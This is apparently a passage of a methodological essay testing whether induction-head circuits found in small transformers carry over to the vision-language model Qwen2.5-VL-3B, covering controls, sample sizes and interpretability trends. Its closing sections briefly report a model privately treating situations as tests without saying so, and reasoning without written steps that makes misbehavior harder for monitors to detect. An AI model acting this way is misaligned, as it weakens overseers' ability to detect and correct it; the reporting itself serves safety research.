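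Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 74% before Huang and colleagues knocked out any heads, but it could have scored 50% from the text alone, so only the accuracy above 50% is evidence that it used the photographs. Huang and colleagues could check this by replacing the example photographs with black images. If the removed heads matter only for matching pictures to names, accuracy should fall to about 50%, and the knockout should then make no further difference.

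Even a perfect score would not show how the model matches the photographs. It might recognize a lion in both and match the concept "lion", much as it would match the word in a text, or it might compare visual features that have no counterpart in language. Only matching by concept would support the idea that images use a circuit built for text.

Huang and colleagues could make a direct comparison using the text versions of Open-MI prompts that they already used to rank the backbone's heads. They could run the text and image versions through Qwen2.5-VL and swap parts of the two circuits, as Nikankin and colleagues did, to test whether the model uses the same components to match a pictured lion as a written one.

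## What the tests have in common and where they differ

All of these studies take a claim from a closely controlled setting and test it in a less controlled one. Usually that means going from a small model to a large one, but it can also mean going from an artificial task to real documents, or from text to images.

| Study | Small model or starting point | Larger model or new setting | Prediction | Did the measure keep its meaning? | Heads removed there, and controls | Sample | Result that would count against the prediction |
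|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Small attention-only text models | Large text models | Induction heads do most in-context learning | Yes | None removed; evidence from timing | 34 models in all | In-context learning improves before induction heads form |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Text models from 70 million parameters | Text models up to 7 billion | Induction heads drive few-shot accuracy | Yes | Yes; random heads, and sparing function-vector heads | 19 tasks, 100 prompts each | Removing them does no more harm than removing random heads |
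| Sabry and Belz | Text model with 0.13 billion parameters | Text models with 0.5 and 1 billion | Stronger induction heads improve in-context learning | Yes | Yes; random heads from the same layers | 19 tasks | Induction scores rise but accuracy doesn't |
| Huang and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | The model inherits, needs and sharpens an induction circuit | Only partly | Yes; no random heads reported | 50 queries | Accuracy stays near 0.74 without the heads |
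| Buzeta and colleagues | 12-layer transformer | Three pairs of Qwen models | Image training shifts binding toward content | Yes, on text | None removed; swapped internal vectors and compared with the text backbone | Three pairs | The ratio of content to position falls |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Artificial searches | Real documents | The same heads retrieve the evidence | Not measured again on documents | Yes; random heads | 120 prompts per model, task and length to choose heads | Masking them does no more harm than masking random heads |
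| Nikankin and colleagues | Text versions of five tasks | Image versions | Both use the same circuit | Yes | Patched components; random components | Three models | The circuits don't overlap, or their parts aren't interchangeable |

Three of these predictions failed at least in part: those of Yin and Steinhardt, Sabry and Belz, and Nikankin and colleagues. Only Huang and colleagues tested a claim about a small transformer by removing heads from a large vision-language model, and they did not report removing random heads as a control.

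The same knockout is also harder to interpret in a model with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues point out that in an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from different heads. MLPs can process the heads' outputs, so the damage from knocking out a head is a less direct measure of its importance. This caution applies to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has an MLP in each of its 36 layers.

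### Five ways in which two circuits can match

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what justifies extending a claim from one language model to another. Trott defines a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data. Researchers usually want to learn about language models in general, but they study a few available ones, and nobody knows what a representative sample would look like.

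It is also unclear what it means for two separately trained models to have the same circuit. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in both. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with cells in different brains, which they compare by function, connections and other properties. Trott proposes five such "axes of correspondence" for circuits:

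- Functional: components in both models do the same thing, wherever they are.
- Developmental: they form at a similar point in training, such as after two billion tokens.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar geometric structures in the models' weights or internal vectors.

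Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary, because different systems can do the same job in different ways. For example, some of the small transformers that Buzeta and colleagues trained used a color-based circuit to bind objects by content, while others used a shape-based one, so they matched in function but not in the relations between their parts.

The claim that varied training data produce in-context learning doesn't fit any of the five axes, because it is about the cause of a circuit rather than its form. Trott treats training data as one factor that might predict which models share a mechanism.

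### Previous-token heads in 36 training runs

Trott tested developmental and positional correspondence on previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine training runs of each size with different random seeds. At 16 points in training, Trott gave the models sentences from ten English stories and calculated each head's average attention to the previous token, the same measure as PHStrength.

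Previous-token attention rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens, in models of every size. A single curve fitted to the highest score in each run explained 95% of the variance. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest models, the heads tended to appear in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. There was some evidence of a peak in the middle layers across model sizes, but the positional results, unlike the developmental results, changed when Trott measured previous-token attention relative to a token's attention to itself.

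The strong agreement in timing comes partly from the shape of the curves. The average correlation between models of different sizes was 0.95, but two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly even if they differ in detail. The models also belong to one family and learned from the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence about a model from another developer. Trott chose them as an easy case, where findings should generalize if they generalize anywhere. The experiment measured only attention, so it can't show that the heads do the same job.

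### Applying the axes to induction heads

Trott considers induction heads especially promising because earlier studies found correspondences on four of the five axes, all but the configurational one. The function of induction heads is also close to a language model's training task of predicting the next token from earlier ones. Researchers did not have to start from an abstract human category and search for it in the network. But Trott acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning.

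These correspondences come from text models. The evidence is much thinner for the step from the two-layer transformer of Huang and colleagues to Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Axis | Evidence in Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some heads attend to the answers in the prompt, and removing them seems to reduce accuracy, but they may not match the images |
| Developmental | Induction scores rise during fine-tuning; no snapshots from the original training |
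| Positional | Some of the strongest previous-token heads are in layers 19 and 31, after most of the induction heads found with the earlier measure |
| Relational | No test of whether previous-token heads supply the induction heads |
| Configurational | No test |

The missing relational test is the most serious gap because an induction circuit consists of a relation between two heads.

### When a result supports a claim

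*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and used a common analysis to look for activity that predicted the people's emotions. They found some because the analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

Similarly, several interpretability methods, including some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses and reporting the uncertainty.

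Ranking Qwen2.5-VL's 576 heads always produces a top five, even if the weights are random. Huang and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the knockouts on held-out queries. They could also rank the heads in a copy of the model with random weights, to see how high the best score would be by chance.

To support a claim, a result must also be more likely if the claim is true than if a rival account is true:

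strength of the evidence = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the rival is true)

A ratio close to one means that the result doesn't favor either account. Suppose there is a 95% chance of a large overlap between the two models' previous-token heads if image training builds on the backbone's induction circuit. The chance would also be about 95% under the rival account that fine-tuning leaves most heads roughly as they were, whether or not the model uses them for images. The ratio would then be about one.

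The inheritance test could have failed, since Huang and colleagues would have had to give up the claim if the previous-token heads had all moved. But that outcome was unlikely under either account, so the test is weak. The higher benchmark scores of larger models are weak evidence for the same reason.

Knockouts are more informative because the rival accounts predict different results when the experimenter removes random heads or spares the function-vector heads.

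Huang and colleagues call their predictions about large models "sharp", but they don't give any numbers, such as how far accuracy should fall. Their joint-training experiments suggest a much riskier prediction. When a small transformer learned both modalities from the start, in-context learning depended mainly on the variety of the modality next to the label. Huang and colleagues suggest that images could become the primary modality in a jointly trained model if the sequence structure favors them.

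Memorising also depended on the second modality. With no class repeated in a prompt, in-weight accuracy fell from about 0.99 to 0.10 as the number of classes in that modality rose from 2,048 to 16,384. Changing the number of classes in the first modality made almost no difference. If this carries over, moving the pictures in the training data closer to or farther from the labels should change how much variety the model needs in its pictures. An account based only on model size or the general quality of the data wouldn't predict that.

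### Why qualitative checks are still useful

A weak test can be worth running if it needs little compute or data and failure would be informative. Trott ran the whole Pythia analysis on a laptop. Huang and colleagues needed only 66 prompts to rank the heads in both models. If they had found no heads that attended to the answers, they would have known that the testbed was misleading before running larger experiments.

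Quick checks can also correct overly broad claims. One check found high induction scores in Pythia models, which use rotary position encoding, contradicting the claim that this encoding "universally suppresses" in-context learning.

How much checking a study needs depends on its purpose. Huang and colleagues write that they are studying in-context learning as a general phenomenon in transformers, not using a simplified model to explain released ones. A rough check is reasonable for that purpose. But they also list as a contribution a validation "demonstrating that the identified circuits are inherited, causally responsible, and dynamically refined", and that claim requires much stronger evidence.

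Trott argues that researchers would still need a way to describe how models resemble one another even if automated tools could soon find the circuits in each new model directly, without generalizing from other models. This is a stronger argument for the theory than for testbeds, because if researchers could map every large model directly, small models would be useful mainly for experiments on training data, which are too expensive to repeat at full scale.

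### How many queries the knockout needs

To detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, an experimenter needs about this many queries in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 0.74 to 0.58,

n = 7.84 · (0.74 · 0.26 + 0.58 · 0.42) / 0.16² ≈ 134

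An experiment with 50 queries per condition has only about a 40% chance of detecting a true effect as large as the one Huang and colleagues measured.

Other comparisons need larger samples:

| Comparison | Accuracies | Queries per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model and model without induction heads | 0.74 and 0.58 | 134 |
| The same comparison in four models, with a 1.25% threshold for each | 0.74 and 0.58 | 190 |
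| Model without previous-token heads and model without induction heads | 0.65 and 0.58 | 754 |
| Intact model at its benchmark score and guessing | 0.5875 and 0.50 | 505 |

These figures treat the conditions as separate samples. Using the same queries in every condition reduces the number needed, by an amount that depends on how many answers change. The main comparison would need about 72 queries if the knockout changed whether the model was right on 24% of them, and about 121 if it changed it on 40%.

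Open-MI has 200 test questions, which is enough for the main comparison in four models. It isn't enough to establish that induction heads matter more than previous-token heads, so the experimenters would have to create more questions. They should also use prompts on which the intact model does well. A model that starts near 0.59 accuracy would lose only nine points even if it were reduced to guessing.

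### An adequate test of the Qwen2.5-VL claim

The experimenters should choose induction heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. A suitable score is the last token's attention to the right name minus its attention to the wrong one. They would then compare the intact model with several altered versions:

- Remove the five strongest induction heads.
- Remove 100 random sets of five heads, and another 100 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the induction heads.
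- Remove the strongest induction heads that aren't also among the top function-vector heads, then do the reverse.
- Replace the example photographs with black images, with and without the knockout.

For every version, they should record how often the model answers with a name from the prompt and whether it can still name ordinary objects without examples. At 200 questions per set, the random sets would require 40,000 answers per model, but each answer is only a word long.

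The combination of results would help distinguish the main explanations:

| Result of removing the induction heads | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls toward 0.50, nearly all answers are still names from the prompt, and random sets do little harm | The heads help choose the right name |
| Accuracy no longer falls when the function-vector heads stay in place | Function-vector heads caused the damage |
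| The model stops answering with names from the prompt | The heads help it copy names or follow the task |
| Random sets from the same layers do as much harm | The layers matter more than these particular heads |
| Accuracy hardly changes | Other heads compensate, or the model uses another mechanism |

If accuracy hardly changed, the experimenters could test whether the chosen heads are sufficient by removing the other heads in the same layers.

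They would also need to test the connection within the circuit. Removing the previous-token heads in early layers should eliminate the induction heads' preference for the right name. If that preference remained, Qwen2.5-VL would be matching names to photographs in some other way, even if it needed its induction heads.

Jiang and colleagues found that removing the heads for object recognition had very different effects in the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, so testing one model isn't enough. A reasonable set would be both of those models, Qwen3-VL-8B and a model from another family, such as Gemma 3.

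Testing the effect of joint training would require training new models on text and images from the start. Two models with a few hundred million parameters could be trained on the same pictures and labels, one with the picture immediately before the label and the other with a written description between them. Repeating this with more varied and less varied pictures would show whether the modality next to the label is the one whose variety matters. These models would be much smaller than Qwen2.5-VL but could learn from real photographs and text.

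### What "production" covers

Huang and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL-3B as "production scale". Most of the vision-language models in these studies have 3 to 32 billion parameters, and all have publicly available weights. IDEFICS-80B is larger, but Huang and colleagues compared only its benchmark scores.

The strongest models of late 2026 are closed. Outsiders can prompt them but can't read their attention weights or remove attention heads, so only the companies that built them could run the test described above.

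Those companies do examine their own models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One language model turns an internal vector into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions helped reveal cases in which Claude internally treated a situation as a test without saying so.

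Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for open models, so outsiders can check the method on those models but can't repeat the audit of Claude. Unlike the tests of induction heads, the method describes what a model represents at some point without identifying which heads produced that representation.

### Less emphasis on complete accounts

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its goals. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. It now focuses on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

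Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although they aren't reliable enough to be its main defense. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes misbehavior harder to detect from its text. The team also investigates why models misbehave, which often depends on what a model was representing internally when it acted.

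Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving practical safety problems directly.

Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is more optimistic about detailed accounts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The evidence includes InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

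Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers would still have to work out how attention heads combine information from different parts of a prompt. But they can use the knockouts and controls described above to test the narrow causal claim that five of Qwen2.5-VL's heads help it match a name to a photograph, without needing a complete account of the model.
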